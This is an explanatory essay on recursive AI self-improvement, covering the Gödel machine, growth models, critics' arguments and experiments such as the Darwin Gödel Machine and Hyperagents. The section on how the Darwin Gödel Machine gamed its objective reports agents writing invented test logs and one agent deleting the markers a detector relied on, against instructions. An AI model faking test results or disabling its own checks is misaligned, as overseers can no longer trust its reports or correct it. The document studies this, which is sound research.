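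Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a system that can rewrite all of its own software, including the part that decides on rewrites. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired it. Chalmers noted in 2010 that nobody had yet implemented one.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which can be any reinforcement learning algorithm, and a program that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms. These describe the hardware, the software the machine starts with, whatever its designers know about the environment, and the goal. The goal takes the form of a utility function, typically the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life:

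utility = E[reward now + reward at the next step + … + reward at the last step]

The E stands for the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. Computing time can count as a cost. The machine then works as follows:

1. The problem solver deals with the environment, and the proof searcher looks for possible rewrites of the software.
2. For each candidate, the searcher tries to prove that switching to it at a certain moment gives higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is.
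3. If it finds a proof, it checks that the moment hasn't already passed.
4. It then runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.
5. If it finds no proof, it changes nothing and keeps searching.

Suppose a candidate rewrite would make one of the searcher's subroutines twice as fast. The machine only has to prove whether switching or not switching has the higher utility, without calculating either one. That may be easy if the rewrite takes little time and the machine will run for a long time afterwards.

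A machine that accepted every small improvement might get stuck with a mediocre design. Schmidhuber avoids this through the comparison in step 2. If the machine keeps its current software, the searcher continues, so the value of keeping it already includes every better rewrite the searcher might find later. A proof must therefore show that changing now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, given the axioms, the utility function and the original search method. The comparison also covers how a rewrite affects later ones, so the machine doesn't need a ladder of fixed rules like the one above version 4. Every rewrite has to serve the current utility function, a safeguard that ordinary learners lack.

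Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove. Because the machine requires proof, it therefore has to ignore some good rewrites even with unlimited computing power. With limited power, it also misses those whose proofs take too long to find. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. But people often adopt improvements without proof. An engineer who finds that a new learning rule works better on ninety out of a hundred problems has good reason to use it.

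Search time is probably the greater obstacle in practice. The original searcher divides its time among short programs that generate proofs, giving longer programs smaller shares. If the programming language has 10 instructions, a particular program of 15 instructions gets 1/10¹⁵ of the time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to produce the proof, the search could take around 10¹⁸ steps, or about 32 years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber's theorem that the search is optimal covers only how search time grows with the difficulty of the proof, and treats the factor of 10¹⁵ as a constant. The machine could remove much of this delay by rewriting its searcher, but it would first have to find a proof using the slow original.

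The Gödel machine is good evidence for premise 2, since it shows that a program can change every part of itself without contradiction. It gives no estimate of how often a real system would find a useful change. Replacing the proof with a weaker verifier, such as a test suite, makes changes far easier to approve, but some harmful changes will also pass.

### How the gains add up

Suppose a system's first change to itself raises its ability by 10 per cent, and each later gain is the previous one multiplied by a number *f*. With *f* = 0.5, the first three gains are 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent. Chalmers uses this example to illustrate diminishing returns. After three rounds, ability is 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 = 1.18 times its starting value. The table continues the calculation for several values of *f*.

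| *f* | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 0.9 | 1.88 | 2.35 | 2.65 |
| 0.98 | 2.40 | 4.93 | about 130 |
| 1 | 2.59 | 6.73 | none |
| 1.2 | 9.5 | about 86,000 | none |

All the systems in the table improve themselves, and each would satisfy the conclusion of the numbered argument if its earlier gains helped produce the later ones. But with *f* = 0.5, improvement nearly stops after a few rounds. Any value below 1 leads to a limit, which may still be very high, while *f* = 1 has no limit. Ten rounds of data would hardly separate *f* = 0.98 from *f* = 1, since measurement error could easily explain the difference between 2.40 and 2.59.

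Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion rests on his proportionality thesis, that a system's ability to design other intelligent systems always grows in proportion to its own intelligence. This corresponds to *f* = 1 or more. If each system is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 rounds.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answers that his argument defines each increase as at least as large as some fixed amount, so the increases can't dwindle. The reply is logically correct, but it leaves open whether another increase of that size is always possible, and Chalmers accepts that one may question this.

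The table counts rounds and leaves out how long they take. A standard way to include time is the equation

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*<sup>*k*</sup>

Here *I* is the system's ability, d*I*/d*t* is how fast it grows, *c* sets the overall pace, and *k* determines how strongly present ability affects further growth. There are three regimes. The examples start from *I* = 1, with *c* = 0.1 and time in months.

- **If *k* is below 1**, ability keeps growing, but the percentage gained each month falls. With *k* = 0.5, it reaches 2.25 after 10 months and 36 after 100.
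- **If *k* equals 1**, growth is exponential. Ability doubles about every seven months.
- **If *k* is above 1**, growth is faster than exponential and becomes infinite at a definite time. With *k* = 2, ability reaches 2 after 5 months, 10 after 9 months, and infinity after 10.

The match with the table is close but not exact. If all rounds take equally long, *f* = 1 corresponds to *k* = 1, and values above 1 mean faster than exponential growth in both cases. But a constant *f* below 1 leads to a ceiling, whereas a *k* below 1 slows growth without stopping it, so "diminishing returns" can mean either. The infinity is an artefact of treating improvement as continuous. With rounds of fixed length, ability is finite after any number of rounds, and physical limits would prevent infinite ability in any case.

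Exponential growth can be slow. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, gives the example of a savings account at 1 per cent interest, which grows exponentially but makes no one rich quickly. Thorstad (2024) calculates in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that at 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Most authors therefore assume faster growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting value after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

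Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also offers a way to see what determines *k*. It divides the design effort applied to a system, which Bostrom calls optimisation power, by the system's recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Suppose that effort grows as *I*<sup>*p*</sup>, because a more capable system does more of the design work, and that difficulty grows as *I*<sup>*h*</sup>. Then *k* = *p* − *h*. If effort grows in proportion to ability (*p* = 1) and difficulty stays the same (*h* = 0), growth is exponential. If difficulty also grows in proportion to ability (*h* = 1), growth is only linear.

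In one scenario, Bostrom assumes that improvement gets easier, with *h* = −1, which gives *k* = 2 if *p* = 1. *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's article, traces this assumption to the idea that past advances in hardware and software doubled the intelligence of AI systems every 18 months. Thorstad replies that hardware has improved much faster than intelligence, so recalcitrance has probably been rising.

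### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

François Chollet, creator of the machine-learning library Keras, attacked the argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In the passages that Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet argues that a brain is only one part of an intelligent system, along with a body, an environment and a culture. He says that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, that children who grow up without human culture don't acquire language, and that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world. If surroundings matter that much, a better learning rule might achieve little on its own, just as a faster conveyor belt doesn't speed up the rest of a factory.

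Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world isn't a random sample of all possible problems, because it has patterns. His example is predicting a coin that may be biased. A program that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is ideal for one particular coin and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of

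(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives the next toss a 151/227 chance of being heads, or about 67 per cent. The rule adjusts to any fixed bias, but it can't detect that a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, which a person would soon notice. Some learners are therefore more general than others in a world with patterns, even if none is best in every conceivable world. This seems a sufficient answer to the theorem, which would apply equally to people anyway.

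The point about surroundings is harder to dismiss, but Yudkowsky answers that proving a learner needs some experience doesn't prove it needs a lot. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, which started without human games and surpassed all human Go players after three days of playing against itself. People had taken centuries to build up their knowledge of the game.

However, AlphaGo Zero's success depended on having a perfect way to check its results. The rules of Go determine who has won, and the program could play as many games as its computers allowed. Only some work on AI can be checked so easily. A computer can measure in seconds whether a new version of a program runs faster, but finding out whether a new training method works in a large model may take weeks and many chips. AlphaGo Zero also kept the learning rule its developers had given it, and Yudkowsky himself says it involved nothing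 he would call seed AI. Its success is good evidence that a machine can use practice in place of knowledge passed down by people when checking takes little time and computing power, but it doesn't provide evidence that a machine can improve its own way of learning.

Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees is better evidence that brains matter. People all have much the same kind of brain, so comparing them reveals little about what a very different brain could do. Chimpanzees' brains differ more from ours, and no chimpanzee has built a rocket. But no person has built a Moon rocket alone either. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish the intelligence of an individual from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for instance with technological artefacts. In their view, individual human intelligence has changed little, so most of what separates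 us from our distant ancestors is probably techne. Reaching the Moon required both human brains and a long accumulation of tools and knowledge.

Chalmers replies to similar objections from other critics by arguing that AI can have a body and a culture too. Developers could put it in a robot, surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a whole environment for it. He concedes that simulating the environment as well may take more resources than simulating a brain alone. His reply defeats the claim that self-improvement is impossible without a human setting, but it gives no reason to expect self-improvement to be fast.

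Chollet finally argues that self-improving loops are common and don't explode. Scientists build better instruments and investors reinvest their profits, but he says bottlenecks and counter-reactions keep scientific progress roughly linear. Yudkowsky replies that world economic output has grown exponentially. That refutes the claim that no complex system grows exponentially, though part of the economic growth came from growth in the number of workers. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to slow a single unified agent. He offers no evidence for that explanation in the reply.

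### Do improvements get harder to find?

Thorstad argues that research gets harder as the easy problems are solved, just as fishing in a pond gets harder when the easy fish are caught and not put back. For each billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending, the US drug regulator approved over forty drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind this growth fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad argues that the decline comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so it would affect machine researchers as well.

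The evidence that ideas become harder to find is strong, but it concerns only *h*, the growth in difficulty. Transistor counts kept growing exponentially because companies added enough money and labour to offset the fall in research productivity. A self-improving AI would supply some of that extra effort itself. Suppose that doubling a system's ability makes the next improvement twice as hard, but also lets it do four times as much useful research, because each copy works better and the same budget pays for more copies. Then *h* = 1 and *p* = 2, and growth is exponential even though research productivity falls. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an explosion build in diminishing research productivity. Whether an explosion would happen also depends on *p*, and so on how much of AI research AI can do.

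His points about bottlenecks and physical limits are reasons to think *p* may be low. If a tenth of a process stays at its old speed, the whole process can run at most ten times faster, however fast the rest becomes. Building factories, mining materials and generating power all take time, and chip makers are already working near the scale of atoms. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but can do no new experiments in physics or biology, and guesses that progress might still be 50 times faster. That would require no more than about 2 per cent of the work to stay at its old speed. If 10 per cent did, as it might if researchers spent that much time waiting for training runs, progress would be just under ten times faster.

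Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. But performance in chess and Go is measured by Elo rating, and every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers had already warned that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. The useful measure here is how much faster a system can produce the next improvement, which neither Elo ratings nor weather forecasts show.

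Chalmers relies heavily on proportionality but defends it only briefly. He expects 10 per cent more intelligence to bring breakthroughs that raise the next generation's intelligence by much more than 10 per cent. As evidence, he observes that a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, where the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems, and that it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. These criticisms are hard to answer, because one early success can't show that returns won't diminish over dozens of generations.

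Chalmers also has a more modest version of the argument, which is easier to defend. Proportionality has to hold only for one type of system, and only for enough steps to get far beyond human ability. The argument then needs some ability, such as programming, that helps a system build successors with more of that ability, and the abilities people care about have to rise along with it. This version meets part of Chollet's objection because it doesn't assume that general intelligence exists. But a program might keep getting better at programming without getting much better at medicine or diplomacy, and Chalmers accepts that how closely such abilities go together is an open question.

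Thorstad's remaining argument is that very fast growth over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and past rapid growth is only weak evidence for it. In 1960, researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The United Nations has since projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The example shows the risk of extrapolating from past growth, but growth can still be large before it levels off. World population was 1.6 billion in 1900, so on the UN projection it will have grown almost sevenfold by 2100. Thorstad also allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His case is therefore much stronger against an intelligence explosion than against a limited period of recursive self-improvement.

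### Conceptual and empirical premises

Premise 1 is true by definition, because a learner, in the sense used here, changes its policy in response to experience. Premise 2 is also conceptual. A learning rule is a procedure that a computer carries out, and the Gödel machine shows how a program can consistently revise even the part of itself that makes the revisions. The developer of a particular system decides whether it may edit its learning rule.

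Premise 3, that a capable enough system could find a better learning rule, is partly conceptual. Better rules exist for many environments, as the two thermostats illustrate, and under Good's definition an ultraintelligent machine could find them. Whether an actual system can find them with the computing power and verifiers it has is an empirical question. Premise 4 is also empirical, because a new rule may speed up learning in chess, say, without making the system any better at inventing rules. The further assumption behind an explosion, that gains stay large for many rounds, is entirely empirical because it depends on *p* and *h*.

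A mathematical proof can't remove this dependence. In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) presents a theorem that an agent which improves itself fast enough will eventually become superintelligent. The two sides mostly disagree about whether an agent would improve itself that fast.

Chojecki's proposal for measuring self-improvement is more useful. Testers compare a system before and after it revises itself, and give the same tests to a frozen copy both times. Suppose the system's score rises from 60 to 70 per cent while the frozen copy's rises from 60 to 66, perhaps because a website used in the tests has become more reliable. Testers then credit the revision with 4 points instead of 10. Chojecki also scores how much of the work of proposing, making and checking the change was done without people. To test premise 4, researchers would have to repeat the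 measurement over several revisions and find out whether the revised system needs less effort to make its next gain than the frozen copy would.

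## How far have systems that modify themselves got in experiments?

AI systems have raised their own test scores in several published experiments, sometimes by a wide margin. In all the main experiments, people set the goal and built the test, and the system could change only part of what it depends on. Some systems generate their own training data, some rewrite the scaffold around a frozen model, and some improve the algorithms and hardware code that later models run on. Most of these experiments demonstrate self-improvement, but recursive self-improvement is harder to show, and few researchers have tested for it directly.

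The test for recursive self-improvement compares a system that has already improved itself with a copy in its original state. Both get the same starting point and the same number of attempts at the next improvement. If the improved system gains more, its earlier changes made it better at improving. A rising score alone doesn't show this, because the score also rises for a program that changes itself at random and keeps the best version.

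### Training on self-made problems

A model can get its own training data by selecting existing text, by acting in an environment and recording what happens, or by writing new examples. Yang and colleagues, who use this classification, want models to get their own data because expert-written data is expensive and human feedback may stop being informative once a model is as good as the people supervising it.

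Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a language model write programming puzzles and then train on them. The loop works as follows:

1. The model writes a short program and an input for it.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program and records the output. It discards programs that crash or give varying results.
3. The same model sees part of this record and has to supply the rest: the output, a possible input, or the program itself.
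4. The interpreter checks the answer.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights, rewarding the model both for solving puzzles and for writing useful ones.

A puzzle is useful if the model sometimes solves it. The reward for writing a puzzle is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the fraction of attempts in which the model solves it, except that a puzzle it never solves earns nothing. A puzzle with a success rate of 25 per cent earns 0.75, and one the model always solves earns 0.

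No person wrote the puzzles, but people chose the three puzzle types, the rewards and the learning rule, none of which changed. Zhao and colleagues started from a coding model with 7 billion weights. Its average score on standard coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent, although the model had practised only on code.

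One of their experiments bears on recursion. When they trained the model only to solve puzzles, not to write better ones, its final average was just 1.4 points lower than with both kinds of training, so learning to write better puzzles contributed little to the result. They did not run the more direct test of whether a trained model teaches a fresh copy better than the original did.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

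Changing a scaffold takes much less computation than retraining a model, because a scaffold is ordinary program code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. It tests each change on a benchmark, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof that the change will help.

The first agent consisted of a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools. One ran commands, and the other displayed and edited files, but only whole files at a time. Zhang and colleagues kept this agent simple on purpose, to make improvement easy to see. They then ran 80 iterations of a loop:

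1. A selection program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change in a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200.
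5. The new agent joins the archive if it still works well enough to modify code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The selection program favours agents that score well and have few working offspring. For an agent that solves a fraction *α* of its tasks and has *n* working offspring, the weight in the draw is

weight = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(*α* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 30 per cent and has no working offspring gets 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be chosen. This keeps the search from making all its attempts within one line of descent.

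People set the goal of scoring well on coding tasks, and the benchmarks' tests served as the verifier. The model's weights, the selection program, the archive and the instructions to o1 stayed fixed. The agent could rewrite its tools and way of working, but not the process that judged the results.

On SWE-bench, where an agent has to fix reported faults in real Python projects, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The useful changes were ones a software engineer might have made. The agents learned to view selected lines and replace text without rewriting the whole file, to try a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt, and to take earlier attempts into account. The best agent did about as well as the best open-source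 agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, but worse than the leading closed ones.

The most informative results come from ablations, in which the researchers removed one part of the system and ran it again. The Polyglot figures here are for the 50 tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
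| Original agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

One version of the system, in which the original agent made every change, comes close to testing recursion. The agents it modified still improved, but they never took over the work of making changes. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so roughly a third of the full system's gain depended on letting improved agents make the changes. The full system also broke its own code less often. Over 80 iterations, about 41 of its new agents (51 per cent) could still edit code, against 26 (32.5 per cent) when the original agent made every change.

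Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, written by the company where some of the researchers worked, concludes that the system's ability to modify its code speeds up its learning. The ablation gives this limited support, because the full system gained more than the ablated version from the same number of iterations. But o1 proposed the improvements in both versions and never changed, so the agents only got better at carrying out o1's proposals. The result also doesn't show that each gain came faster than the one before.

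The difference in cost also complicates the comparison. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run with the original agent making every change cost about $10,000. The full system cost roughly $730 per percentage point gained, and the simpler one $530. The simpler version's progress tapered off, so doubling its budget might not have closed the gap, but nobody tested this. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is unlikely to be luck. They report only one run on SWE-bench.

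Some of the improvement probably came from fixing weaknesses in the starting scaffold. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in that scaffold, it solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, no more than its predecessor. In the best evolved scaffold, it solved 59.5 per cent. This is good evidence that the evolved scaffold was not tailored to one model, but it also suggests that the starting scaffold had limited what good models could do. If the starting scaffold had included a better editing tool, the system would have had less room to improve.

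### How the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed its objective

The agents sometimes reported running tests they had not run. When the context was very long, the model would write a command and an imaginary result as plain text, including a list of passed tests. According to Sakana AI, these invented logs then became part of the model's context, so it later treated its changes as properly tested.

Zhang and colleagues tried to use the loop to fix this. They had the agent's code insert markers into the record whenever it really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2 points, earning more for real tool use and for fewer imitations.

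Over 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67 through changes such as removing invented tool results from its output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had deleted the code that inserted the markers the detector relied on, despite an instruction not to change them. The detector therefore found no imitations, although the underlying fault remained.

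The agents could not see the detection code, and Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of gaming was more frequent when agents could see it. They discovered the deletion because the archive records every change. Checking that record worked for one edit to one file, but would be much harder with thousands of changes, and a change in a network's weights can't be read in the same way.

The main experiment carried a related risk because the information o1 received on SWE-bench included the benchmark's private tests, so it could have proposed changes that gave the right answers. Zhang and colleagues read logs and modifications and found no sign of this. The gains with other models also make it unlikely that memorised answers explain much of the result.

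### Hyperagents and the test for recursion

The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at improving itself only because modifying a coding agent is itself a coding task. An agent that got better at writing poetry would be no better at rewriting its own program. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) addressed this limitation in *Hyperagents*, a project led, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang. A hyperagent is a program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that modifies the program, including its own code. The researchers initially instructed the meta agent only to modify any part of the code, leaving it to decide what to change.

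The system could not change the frozen models, the tasks or the scoring. In the main experiments, it also could not change how parents were selected. In one set of runs, the system worked on two jobs at once for 100 iterations. It predicted whether conferences had accepted or rejected research papers, and wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores over five runs on test tasks not used during the search.

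| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent never changes | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The hyperagent's lead over the version with a fixed meta agent was statistically significant on both jobs, but its lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not. The starting agent scored 0 on paper decisions because it didn't give its answers in the required format, though the underlying model could have judged at least some papers correctly. Part of the rise to 0.71 therefore came from learning to write "accept" or "reject" in the right place.

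Zhang and colleagues then ran the most direct test of recursion among these experiments. They used meta agents that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots to improve an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent, so it could still change the grader but not itself, and gave it 50 iterations. Their measure, improvement@50, is the best new grader's test score minus the starting grader's score.

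| Taken over from the earlier runs | Median improvement@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

The experienced meta agents were far better at producing improvements in a subject they had never worked on. Transferring only the task agent helped much less, so the benefit came from the procedure for making changes. Meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.00 when the researchers gave them the same job. The experienced agents' result meets the test for recursion, at least for one step.

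The hyperagents' code shows that they had learned to keep records without being asked. They added a program to track scores over time and a file of notes about what had worked. In one run, version 55 predicted paper decisions with 63 per cent accuracy but was too harsh. Version 66 accepted 94 per cent of the papers, and its accuracy fell to 52 per cent. In its notes, the hyperagent attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous version and proposed explicit grounds for rejection. Keeping such records is useful on almost any job, which probably explains why the skill carried over.

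The size of the effect is uncertain. The starting grader scored 0 because of its output format, so an inexperienced meta agent had to get past that problem before any improvement could show in the score. In four of five runs it made almost no progress in 50 iterations, and in the fifth it reached 0.13. The gap between 0.00 and 0.63 may partly reflect which meta agents got past the formatting problem.

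A longer experiment supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents keep modifying themselves for 200 iterations on the grading job. Those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Experience helped a lot at the start but gave no clear advantage by the end. The frozen meta agents had already reached 0.63 after 50 iterations, so another 150 iterations with self-modification seem to have added almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues accept that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

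They also let the system rewrite how it selects parents. Starting from random choice, it soon reinvented a standard method that adds a bonus for agents with few offspring. The average score on papers and robots was 0.43 with random selection, 0.49 with the system's own rule and 0.53 with a rule written by people. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment shows that a system can redesign this part of its search, but not yet that it can do so better than a person.

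A run of 100 iterations on papers and robots used about 84 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Making modifications used about 33 million. Testing them used the rest, more than half of the total, even though each paper needed only a yes or no.

### Choosing ancestors and judges

Several other successors have changed how the search works. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, from the Saudi university KAUST, addresses a weakness in the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), its designers found that an agent's benchmark score is a poor measure of its potential to produce better agents. They measure that potential using all of an agent's descendants, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this measure clade-level metaproductivity. An agent that solves 30 per cent of its tasks but has descendants that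 solve 50 per cent may be a better ancestor than one that solves 40 per cent but has no better descendants.

The measure comes closer to what recursion requires because it is based on the improvements that follow from an agent. But it is not by itself a test of recursion, since descendants may score well because they inherited a useful tool rather than because they are better at making changes.

Earlier systems usually based a change on one agent's failure at one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same task to find out which inherited traits made the difference. For example, if two agents fail and a third succeeds after searching the code first, searching first is a better candidate for a general rule than anything in the log of a single failed attempt.

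Another approach is to improve the evaluator along with the agent. University of Cambridge researchers describe one such system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). This could help when a fixed test becomes too easy, but without a verifier that the system can't alter, the evaluator might drift towards rewarding whatever the agents already do. The researchers call the work preliminary and say longer searches are needed to find out how far the approach can go.

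Live-SWE-Agent develops its own tools while it works on a software task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, by contrast, would stop changing once someone took it out of the experiment and put it to use. Live-SWE-Agent has adaptive autonomy if it keeps a tool for later tasks. If it starts each task afresh, its learning is as short-lived as learning from a prompt.

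### AlphaEvolve: better algorithms and hardware code

A system can also help its successors by improving the software and chips they depend on. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores new versions. AlphaEvolve selects good earlier versions from a database and shows them to Gemini language models, which propose edits. The function runs and scores each new program, and the promising ones enter the database for later rounds.

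The method needs a score that a computer can calculate, which some engineering problems provide. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best, which came from a method published in 1969.

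The result closest to self-improvement came from AlphaEvolve, which sped up one of the kernels used to train Gemini (small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip). The kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, it sped up the production of a part of itself. But the weights of those models did not change during the search, and people decided which results to use.

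A 1 per cent saving shortens a 100-day training run by one day. If another saving of that size came every six months, training would speed up by about 2 per cent a year, far more slowly than is assumed in arguments for an intelligence explosion. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and the feedback loop as taking months. They did not measure whether a Gemini model trained with the faster kernel made AlphaEvolve better at finding the next improvement. There is little reason to expect that it did, because finishing training a day earlier does not make a model more capable.

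### Can a system recognise a better answer?

Python interpreters and benchmark tests provide feedback from outside the system. If a model has to judge its own work, it can improve only if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this difference the generation-verification gap, and measures it as the quality of a model's answers after the model has filtered them, minus the quality before.

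Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It then checks its answers and keeps 54 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. About 82 per cent of the 66 answers it keeps are right, a gap of 22 points over its original 60 per cent. If it trains on those answers and learns to match their quality, its score can rise to about 82 per cent.

The next round may bring no improvement, because the remaining errors will tend to be those that the model mistook for right answers. If it now keeps nine in ten of its answers whether they are right or wrong, the share of right answers stays at 82 per cent, the gap is zero, and the model can learn nothing more from judging its own answers.

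Song and colleagues found this pattern in practice: the gap shrank towards zero within two or three rounds of repeating the process. The gap also depended on the task. It was almost zero on factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking is much easier in principle, only the largest models they tested could benefit. With suitable ways of checking, the gap grew with the amount of computing used to train the model, so a stronger model may have more room to improve itself. This gives some support to recursion, though the stronger models in this study got their strength from ordinary training.

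The Darwin Gödel Machine's invented test logs are a later example of the same weakness. An agent that accepts its own false report has no gap to exploit, however well it codes. In the main experiment, the benchmark's tests caught such failures because they actually ran.

*Absolute Zero* avoids the problem by using an interpreter, which doesn't make mistakes about what a program outputs. This is why so many self-improvement experiments are about code and mathematics. The *Hyperagents* experiment on accepting or rejecting papers is an exception, but it used past human decisions as its verifier. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that agreeing with reviewers is different from writing a good review, and that the model may have remembered some published outcomes.

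Stored experience has a related limit. The Dream-RSI system practises on simulations built from records of its earlier searches to get better at choosing what to explore next. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that replaying such records adds no independent information. The system may use its past experience more efficiently, but it needs new trials to learn anything the records do not contain.

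### Losing variety

A model that trains on its own output can gradually lose whatever it rarely produces. If an idea appears in 1 per cent of its answers, there is a 37 per cent chance that a sample of 100 answers won't include it. A model trained only on that sample has no example of the idea, so the next sample is even less likely to contain it. More ideas can be lost this way in each round, and there is no outside data to restore them.

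Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with a small language model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained each new version on text generated by the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and after several rounds some of the output was nonsense. The decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original human-written data in the training set.

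Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. In their mathematical model, the error grows steadily if each round's data replaces the previous round's. If new data is added to the old, the error stays below a fixed limit however many rounds follow. Their experiments with language models gave consistent results. Collapse is therefore a serious risk when old data is discarded, but that doesn't rule out all training on a model's own output.

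Filtering for correct answers prevents nonsense, but it can still reduce the variety of a model's answers. Suppose a model solves problem A in 50 per cent of its attempts and problem B in 5 per cent. After training on its successes, it solves A in 90 per cent of its attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate with one attempt at each problem has risen from 27.5 to 45 per cent. With 100 attempts at each, the original model would almost certainly have solved both problems, while the trained one can solve only A.

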